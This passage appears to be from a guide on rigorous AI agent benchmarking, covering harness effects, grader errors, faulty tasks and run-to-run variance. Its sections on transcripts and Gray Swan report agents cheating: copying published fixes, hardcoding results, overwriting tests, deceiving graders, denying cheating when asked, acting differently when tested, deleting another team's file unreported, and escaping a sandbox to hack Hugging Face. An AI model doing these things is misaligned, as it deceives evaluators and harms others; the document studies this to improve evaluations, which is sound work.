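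Ordinary failures should not be rerun. Liu and Han found that their failed coding tasks passed more than half the time on a second attempt, even though nothing had been fixed.

A company that wants to know how well the agent will serve its customers may prefer to count provider errors as failures, since customers will run into them too. Reporting all three counts (60, 30 and 10) lets readers apply the rule that suits their purpose.

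### Two scores for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic published a score of 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 and has since updated. One entry on the official leaderboard lists the same model at 80.4%. The figures below that OpenAI and Anthropic published come from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), and the rest come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, is included for comparison.

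| Who published the score | Harness | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | 84.3 | About 81 |
| OpenAI | Unknown | 83.4 | 88.0 |
| Official leaderboard | Claude Code or Codex CLI | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Official leaderboard | Terminus 2 | 80.4 | 78.2 |

Each company's figures show its own model ahead, by about 3 points in Anthropic's and 4.6 in OpenAI's. On the leaderboard, the two models are level when each runs in its developer's harness.

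The harness is one known difference between the runs in which Fable 5 scored 84.3% and 80.4%. On the leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 2.7 points lower in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own harness, than in Claude Code. But each of those leaderboard scores has a margin of error of at least 2 points, so the 2.7-point gap may be due to chance.

Safeguards may be another difference. Fable 5 screens prompts for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to Digital Applied, a safeguard stopped the model in 20.9% of the trials in Anthropic's test, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5's score of 84.3% therefore reflects the work of both models. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but no handover, scored 88.0%. If the handover explains the whole 3.7-point difference, it lowered the pass rate in the affected trials by about 18 points.

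The leaderboard runs may have handled flagged prompts differently. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code also switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, but recorded the switch in a separate log entry that a tester could easily miss. Elsewhere, the model might refuse. But refusals alone can't explain the Terminus 2 score. If 20.9% of those trials had ended in a refusal and counted as failures, the score could not have exceeded 79.1%.

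Anthropic used maximum effort and averaged five trials per task. The leaderboard also used five trials, but it lists only the agent, the model, the date, the two organisations and the accuracy. It doesn't list the effort, memory, token limits or treatment of refusals. The leaderboard's figures also vary between copies. Snorkel AI lists Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.8%, with an earlier date, instead of 83.1%.

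GPT-5.5's scores are even harder to explain. These sources don't explain the 4.6-point gap between OpenAI's figure and the leaderboard's. The origin of Anthropic's figure of about 81% is also unclear. R&D World describes it as a mini-SWE-agent result, but Digital Applied writes that Anthropic took competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports.

Different setups sometimes produce similar scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% on the same benchmark in Codex CLI, according to Snorkel AI, and 87.27% in Terminus 2, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Similar scores don't prove that the conditions matched, because the effects of different conditions can cancel out, and scores have less room to vary when a model solves most of the tasks.

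Newer scores can be just as hard to trace to their run conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* gives GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% at maximum effort, 3.1 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of about two of the benchmark's 66 tasks. The page reports cost and token use, but not the harness, the time limit or the memory.

### What a report must state

Official guidance on this is recent and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft is meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international network of government AI institutes, also applies to many agent tests, but for harness design and test environment setup it refers readers to the NIST draft and other work,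 including a protocol from the evaluation organisation METR.

For someone else to reproduce an agent's score, or to explain why theirs differs, the report needs to state:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the run
- the harness, its version and any settings the tester changed
- the benchmark's full version number, since on Terminal-Bench a change in the first digit means that old trials need rerunning and a change in the second means that they need regrading
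- the number of tasks and of trials per task
- the reasoning effort, the maximum response length and the token budget, including whether the budget counts resent text
- the reserved memory and processor time, and the limit at which the system ends a trial
- the limits on time and steps
- what the agent could reach on the network
- how many trials ended in errors, timeouts or refusals, and how the tester scored or reran them
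- any other model that answered in place of the one under test
- whether the tester ran the competing models or copied their scores
- the tokens used and the total cost.

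## Checking tasks, graders and transcripts

A tester can document every run condition and still publish a wrong score, because some tasks may be impossible, the grader may make mistakes, or agents may find the answers without doing the work. A small pilot can reveal these problems before the full run. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on τ-bench trials, then had to discard the results because they discovered that the agent in the benchmark's official code included worked examples copied from the test.

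For a benchmark of 200 tasks, a pilot might use 30 tasks, drawn at random, and two or three different agents. If 20 of the 200 tasks have a fault, the pilot has about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. If only four do, that chance falls to 48%. A pilot that reveals no problems is therefore good evidence against widespread faults, but not against isolated ones.

### Tasks that are impossible or too easy

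Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call a task valid when an agent can solve it if and only if it has the skill being tested. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts are therefore invalid. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes checks that outside services are available, that nothing remains from earlier trials, that the agent can't reach the answers, and that a program can solve each task automatically. The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task faults in seven, grading faults in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten.

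τ-bench had one of the most surprising faults. Some of its customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct database at the end is the same as at the start. An agent that does nothing at all also leaves the database unchanged, and it passes. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the shop section. On the airline tasks, the idle agent therefore beat GPT-4o's 35%.

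Testing whether an agent can refuse is reasonable, but this grader scored silence the same as a refusal, which makes the total hard to interpret. Suppose an agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, or 60%. If those include all 19 that an idle agent passes, it solved only 11 of the other 31, or 35%. A tester can report the two groups separately, or require the agent to tell the customer why the change isn't possible.

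Simple programs that follow a fixed script can find many such faults without any model costs. For the lamp refund, four would be useful:

| What the script does | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Replays the recorded solution | Pass | The task is impossible or the grader is too strict |
| Does nothing | Fail | The grader doesn't require the refund |
| Refunds nothing and sends the customer every record it can read | Fail | The grader only searches the message for the right text |
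| Refunds the lamp and also the kettle | Fail | The grader overlooks side effects |

The third script would have exposed another fault in τ-bench. An agent could pass 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks by copying the whole database into its answer.

The pilot's results can also point to faults. A seemingly easy task that every agent fails may be impossible, and a hard task that every agent passes may have a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one type of task in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark. The agent was supposed to make a web application contact a certain server, but the grader also accepted contact from the agent itself. Success rates fell by 10% after the team blocked this shortcut.

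### What τ-bench's makers repaired

Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, later released τ³-bench, with corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. It replaces wrong expected actions, clarifies ambiguous tasks and tightens the grading. The announcement doesn't mention the tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, so anyone who uses τ³-bench should first run a do-nothing agent on it.

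HAL, the Princeton leaderboard, dropped the faulty tasks from τ-bench's airline set. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* contains only the other 26. Some of the dropped tasks had answer keys that required agents to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling flights they weren't allowed to cancel. Scores on the 26 tasks are not comparable with scores on all 50.

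Some faults come from the policy itself. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) examined the airline and shop rules in τ²-bench, the version before τ³-bench. The airline doesn't let customers change a basic economy flight, but they can upgrade to a better cabin, where flight changes are allowed. The policy has no rule on whether an agent may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight, but the grader accepts only one answer in each task.

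Gaps of this kind affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Cao ran three models four times on each task. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of trials on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models scored only about 5 points lower on the seven than on the rest. Removing the seven tasks widened GPT-5's lead over Kimi-K2-Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Chance may explain part of this, because the three models passed 9, 12 and 10 of 28 trials on the ambiguous tasks and so differed by at most three trials.

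There is stronger evidence that the tasks are faulty. τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified. It edited the customers' instructions and the expected actions, but not the policy. Two tasks now have opposite answers to the question about upgrading first. Adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both, and any future task with the same problem.

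The shop's policy also has two gaps, but they caused no failures because the shop's tools reject the disputed actions. The airline's tools leave the agent to check most eligibility rules itself.

An unclear task can still be a valid one. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected test of data engineering, keeps 32 table columns with ambiguous descriptions on the grounds that a good agent should handle ambiguity. It removes 30 others because experts who tried to determine the right values agreed only 57.8% of the time. Ambiguity is fair if the agent can ask a question or the grader accepts every reasonable reading. The score depends on luck if the agent has to guess which reading the task's writer intended.

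### Microsoft's audit of two coding benchmarks

*Iteratively improving public benchmarks* (Wu and Jiang, November 2026) describes a Microsoft audit of the coding benchmarks DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0. The team examined failed runs and flagged 22 tasks.

| Main cause | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader design | 6 | 4 |
| Ambiguous task, or one that is hard to grade | 5 | 4 |
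| Test environment | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

The ten tasks are 15% of Terminal-Bench 4.0. If they were all impossible, no agent could score more than 84.8%. Some may be solvable but harder than they should be, and some flags may be wrong. Terminal-Bench's maintainers decide whether each reported fault is real before they change a task. Microsoft submitted its own fixes where nobody else had.

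Failed runs are a good place to look for tasks that reject correct work, but not for graders that accept bad work, because those trials count as passes. To measure how common faults are across the benchmark, a tester has to check a random sample of tasks, including ones that agents pass. *SALUS* (2026) did this for BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, and reviewers found errors in 68 of 200 random tasks (34%). BIRD's maintainers later revised the benchmark but left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged.

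How auditors choose tasks can explain large differences between published error rates. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding flawed tests in 59% of the tasks it examined. Those were 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, picked because they already looked problematic. When OpenAI audited all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, it found that about 30% were broken. Because the tasks were chosen differently, the two figures don't show that SWE-bench Verified was the worse benchmark.

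A benchmark with faulty tasks can still be a fair guide to which agent is better, even if it is a poor guide to how much work an agent can do. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) describes the audit that led to Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 57% of the 28 faulty tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its test failed any agent that changed a single byte of the database file, although the instructions didn't forbid this. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order).

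The Terminal-Bench auditors also raised the time, memory and processor limits so that the reference solution had at least 1.5 times what it needed. Evaluators can apply the same rule in a pilot before running any model.

### When the grader is wrong

A grader can accept a trial that didn't succeed (a false pass) or reject one that did (a false failure). KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, had false passes because its grader varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised the share of programs graded as correct by 31 points. OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, had false failures because 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke when websites changed their layout or addresses. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

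Two numbers describe how accurate a grader is. Its sensitivity is the share of truly successful trials that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly failed trials that it fails. The score that the tester sees is then

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity 90%. For an agent that truly succeeds in 60% of trials, the observed rate is

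0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.57 + 0.04 = 61%

In 100 trials, the grader wrongly fails three and wrongly passes four, so the errors almost cancel. For an agent with a true rate of 20%, the same grader gives

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.19 + 0.08 = 27%

Now the grader wrongly fails one trial and wrongly passes eight. The weaker agent gains much more because it has more failures for the grader to pass by mistake, so the gap between the two agents shrinks from 40 points to 34.

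A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second agent, this is (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 20%. The result depends heavily on the specificity, especially for weak agents. If the grader's specificity is really 85%, an observed rate of 27% means a true rate of only 15%. An observed rate below 1 − specificity gives a negative answer, which means at least one of the estimates is wrong.

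To estimate a grader's sensitivity and specificity, a person can grade a random sample of pilot trials without seeing the grader's verdicts. The person needs both the transcript and the end state of each trial. If the person finds 40 successes and 60 failures, and the grader passes 38 of the 40 successes and fails 54 of the 60 failures, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 90%.

Checking only the trials that the grader passed gives the precision, which is the share of those passes that are real. In the example above, 57 of the stronger agent's 61 passes are real, or 93%, compared with 19 of 27, or 70%, for the weaker agent. The grader is the same in both cases, so a precision measured with one agent doesn't carry over to another.

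The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose two agents both succeed in 50% of trials, but the second describes its failures as successes so convincingly that the grader's specificity drops from 90% to 70%. If sensitivity is 95% for both, the first agent scores 52.5% and the second 62.5%. The pilot should therefore include trials from every agent being compared, or at least from several with different styles.

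### How accurate model judges are

Many graders are language models, which testers also use to search transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used a tool called Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to look for specific behaviour in agents' records. People then checked some of the flagged trials on three benchmarks. They confirmed 87% of 49 flags for agents breaking instructions on one benchmark and 94% of 36 on another. On the third, they confirmed all 31 flags for agents checking their own work. Claude Sonnet 4 also applied one set of the judging instructions, and its results agreed well with GPT-5's (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

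These are precision figures. The team didn't measure how many cases the judge missed, because that would have meant reading many long, unflagged transcripts.

Accuracy looks higher in *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 agent trajectories labeled for whether the agent behaved safely. Two people reviewed every trajectory, a third settled disagreements, and only five labels changed. However, an automatic process had created the trajectories and filtered out many errors before the review, and the reviewers could see the labels. A judge grading a new agent's ordinary work has none of these advantages.

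How often people agree with a judge depends on what it is judging. For example, people agreed with the ShellBench judge on most criteria but rejected about half of the flags on ThinkingBox's simulated customer. A judge can also make the same error consistently. In WebArena, a test of using websites, the judge accepted empty replies to questions whose correct answer is "N/A". Running the script that does nothing would have revealed this error in minutes, whereas a random sample of good agents' answers might never contain it.

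Rare behaviour is particularly hard to count. Suppose agents cheat in 1% of trials, and a judge catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of honest trials. In 10,000 trials, it will flag 95 cheating trials and 198 honest ones, so about two thirds of the flags are wrong. A person should confirm each flag before the tester changes a score.

### Shortcuts in the transcripts

An agent can give an answer that is correctly graded as right without having done any of the work. Kapoor and colleagues found several forms of this besides the agents that looked up the benchmark's answers online. On AssistantBench, which asks for information from the web, some agents did better by guessing from common patterns than by searching. On two science benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

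Agents with web access can end up taking such shortcuts in most trials. In Liu and Han's first runs of their harness comparison, agents could use the internet, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, they fetched the published fix from GitHub. Those trials measured whether an agent could find an existing fix. Liu and Han discarded them and blocked all network access except to the model.

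Telling agents not to cheat works less well. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks and checked 1,518 transcripts individually. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of trials on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. A strict warning reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet eight models still cheated in some of the trials they passed, and four models cheated more under some warnings. Earlier audits of another security benchmark had found far less cheating, including a NIST audit that found it in 0.3% of records, so the rate has to be measured separately for each test.

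Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested on security tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

The tester should keep the answers and the grader where the agent can't read or change them. A password alone may not be enough. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%. Agents can also escape the test environment. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents did this in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to look for the answers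 to a security evaluation.

Failed trials are worth checking just as closely. On three of HAL's benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle in the test setup, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% or more of failed tasks. The same was true of 2% to 28% of successful trials, depending on the benchmark. Without these obstacles, the agent might still have failed because of a later mistake. But a tester who sees the same missing file in ten transcripts can fix the problem before the full run.

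### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each version of a scenario runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

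The table gives some of the rates from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23 gets 8%, and so does a model that cheats 8% of the time in every scenario. The first model might be safe for a company whose work never resembles those two scenarios.

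Readers also can't subtract these rates from scores on other benchmarks, because how often an agent cheats depends on whether the task offers a shortcut. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash can't look up an answer if the network is closed and the files aren't there. The tracker is more useful as a guide to which agents' transcripts need the closest reading. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them for the faults described above.

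### What to do with trials that cheated

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks once. Agent A passes 70 but looks up the answer in 15 of those. Agent B passes 62 and looks up the answer in two of them. Neither agent looks up answers in the trials it fails.

| Rule for these trials | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 70% | 62% |
| Count them as failures | 55% | 60% |
| Exclude them | 64.7% (55 of 85) | 61.2% (60 of 98) |

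Agent A wins under two rules and loses under one. Excluding the trials helps it because agents may be most likely to look up answers to tasks they can't solve, and those tasks are then left out of its score. Counting those trials as failures may understate A's score, because A might have solved some of the 15 without help, which would put its score between 55% and 70%.

The best rule depends on why the shortcut was available. If the tester left the web open and never prohibited looking things up, the test was at fault, and the tester should close the route and rerun all tasks for both agents, as Liu and Han did. If the agent broke an explicit rule or altered the tests, the trial should count as a failure, since a customer would not accept that behaviour either. In both cases, the tester should fix the rule before seeing which agent benefits, apply it to every agent, and publish the number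 of affected trials. Reading only the winner's transcripts would introduce a new bias, because undetected cheating would remain in the other agents' scores.

### When the model recognises the test

Some agents in HAL searched for the benchmark by name, so they had worked out which test they were taking. This can change a score even if the agent never finds the answers online, because the model may remember them from its training data. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* explains that, to prevent this, Terminal-Bench marks its data with a canary string, a unique piece of text with a request to leave the data out of training. The string helps only if developers filter for it, and copies of a task on other sites may lack it.

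An agent may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. Suppose a support agent asks for the customer's agreement before a refund in 95% of the trials it recognises as tests, and in 80% of all other conversations. If it recognises 60% of the trials, its benchmark score will be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80%, or 89%. Even if every task and verdict is correct, that score is 9 percentage points higher than the 80% rate customers will see in ordinary work.

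To check for memorised answers, a tester can change the names, amounts and dates in some tasks without changing the difficulty. In the lamp task, the order could contain two chairs, with the second one broken. A clear drop in scores on the changed versions suggests that the agent had memorised the originals. It is harder to detect whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. A tester can search the transcripts for remarks about being tested and compare the agent's behaviour in trials with and without them, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Tasks based on recent, anonymised customer requests, with realistic records and no mention of a benchmark, give the agent fewer clues that it is being tested.

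## Repeating runs and measuring consistency

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even if the tester has kept every setting the same, repaired any faulty tasks and corrected the grader. The tester can't tell from a single run whether the agent always passes a task or passes it half the time, so they have to run each task more than once.

### Why an unchanged agent gives different results

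A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose that at temperature 1, "check" has a probability of 60% and "search" has 40%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the more likely word, "check".

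Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, its output can vary between runs because computers round their intermediate results. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6 in one order and 0.6000000000000001 in another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) explains that a model's rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, an error this small can change which one the model picks.

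Slow or failing tools also make results vary. For example, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) counted any answer that took more than 120 seconds as wrong.

### How a small difference grows

Before each step, the model reads everything so far, including its own earlier words. One different word changes the probabilities of every later word, and a different tool call also returns different information.

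Bjarnason and colleagues compared trajectories from repeated trials to find the first token at which they differed. For one coding agent, the median position of that token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 delayed the split but did not prevent it, and both positions are near the very start of a trajectory.

In one pair of trials at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Paginator, a class in the web framework Django. The two outputs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent picked one file without checking and searched only there. It later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the code, and failed the task. The other agent searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

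However, most differences in wording are harmless. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gave agents the same requests repeatedly and measured how similar their tool calls were, with 1 as the maximum. The choice and order of tools scored 0.87 on average, and the arguments scored 0.69. Agents got 90.2% of results right where the choice and order of tools were most consistent, and 61.2% where they were least consistent. Variation in the arguments had no clear link with success. This doesn't prove that changing the order of tools causes failures, because hard tasks might cause both the changes and the failures. But when testers compare two trajectories, the first point where the agent called a different tool is a good place to start.

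### Ten runs of the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these differences change a benchmark score. They ran three models on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

- Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized general model
- DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding
- Devstral-2, a larger coding model.

Each model ran in two harnesses, the team's own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one its developer recommends. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the mean score in percent and the standard deviation, a measure of how far single runs typically fall from the mean.

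| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. A team that ran it once before and once after a prompt change that had no effect could have reported a gain of 5.4 points.

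At temperature 0, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the recommended temperature in all six comparisons. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation, but temperature 0 clearly doesn't remove it. Temperature 0 can also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in nano-agent and 15 in R2E-Gym. A tester who uses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may therefore measure a worse agent than the one people use.

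Chance can't explain the largest difference in the table. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, many times the standard deviation in either harness. Nano-agent also allowed up to 500 tool calls, compared with 100 in R2E-Gym.

These are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they are well below today's best. Their harnesses also never condensed the conversation, unlike many commercial ones. But newer models' results vary too. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs of each of five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 42% of tasks had at least one pass and at least one failure. Of the 180 passes in the agents' first runs, 68 were on tasks that the same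 agent failed at least once in its other four runs. A task's result has more chances to change over five runs than over two, so these percentages are not comparable with the 13% flip rate Liu and Han found between pairs of coding runs.

A stronger model can be more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) used a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, to test agents that look for the causes of faults. With Luna, three runs of one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76%. Across the methods tested, replacing Luna with Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The share solved in some runs but not others fell from between 32% and 36% to 7% or 8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from cases that Luna could already solve some of the time.

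### pass@k and pass^k

The score for a run hides most of this variation, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Two measures show what happens on individual tasks:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. It rises as k grows.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k trials succeed, averaged over tasks. It falls as k grows.

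At k = 1, both are equal to pass@1, the ordinary success rate. To estimate them for larger k, the tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. For one task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, and is 0 if k is larger than n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. The formula for pass@k subtracts the share that contain only failures from 1. The tester then averages the results over all tasks.

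Suppose an agent refunds the right lamp in 8 of 10 trials, and the tester wants to estimate pass^5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten trials, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 56/252, or about 22%. The estimate for pass@5 is 100%, because only two trials failed, so every group of five includes a success.

A simpler method is to raise the success rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. This would be right if the agent's true success rate were known to be 80%, but 8 out of 10 is only an estimate of it. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the simpler method gives results that are too high on average, because lucky results raise the answer more than unlucky ones lower it.

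For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^2 of 25%. In two trials, it has a 25% chance of no successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Squaring the observed success rate gives 0%, 25% and 100% in these three cases, for a weighted average of 37.5%. The counting formula gives 0%, 0% and 100%, for a weighted average of 25%, which matches the true value.

### Two agents that both score 50%

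The tester must calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because it can't be worked out from the overall success rate. Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have an expected overall success rate of 50%, but the chance of succeeding in two independent runs of the same task (pass^2) averages 25% for agent A and 50% for agent B.

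| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 97% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% |
| Flip rate between two runs | 50% | 0% |

Raising the overall 50% to the fifth power gives 3% for both agents, which is badly wrong for B.

A single run can't distinguish the two agents, and comparing scores from several runs might not either. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, agent A's scores would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 percentage points, even though half of its task results change from one run to the next. Stable scores are therefore poor evidence that an agent is consistent.

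Real agents fall between these extremes. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. On average, 37% of tasks would have mixed results in a group of five trials, even though the standard deviation of the overall score was only 1.5 points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, which leaves 27% of tasks with mixed results.

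A high pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the successful trial and discard the others. Good tests make this possible for code. But an agent that refunds the wrong item has changed the shop's records before its next attempt, whereas pass@k assumes that every trial starts from the same clean state.

### Twenty trials per task in ThinkingBox

ThinkingBox gives a more detailed picture, with 507 business tasks and 20 trials per task. The table lists six of the 18 models that Li and colleagues tested. They reported the three percentages and the numbers of tasks that always or never passed, and the number with mixed results is the remainder.

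| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 | Tasks always passed | Mixed results | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 91.1% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 86.8% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
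| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 89.4% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

Qwen3.8-27B passed 453 of the 507 tasks at least once but only 38 every time, so its failures were spread over almost the whole benchmark, as agent A's would be. GPT-6 Astra is closer to agent B, since it gave the same result in all 20 trials on three quarters of the tasks.

The counts also show what share of each model's failed trials were on tasks it never passed. For GPT-6 Astra, the share is 70%, because it failed all 20 trials on 147 tasks, which makes up 2,940 of its roughly 4,230 failed trials. The share is 62% for Claude Opus 5, 22% for Qwen3.8-27B and 14% for Kimi-K3.

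GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point in pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra is far ahead on pass^20 and far behind on pass@20. Kimi-K3 has successful trajectories for nearly every task, so a tester who wants to improve it can compare these with failed ones to find where they diverge. GPT-6 Astra has no successful trajectory for 147 tasks, so the tester would have to check whether it misreads a policy or lacks some skill.

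Faulty tasks may explain some of the cases where a model never passed a task, but they can't explain most of them. Kimi-K3 failed every trial on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed, and at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never passed, at least once each.

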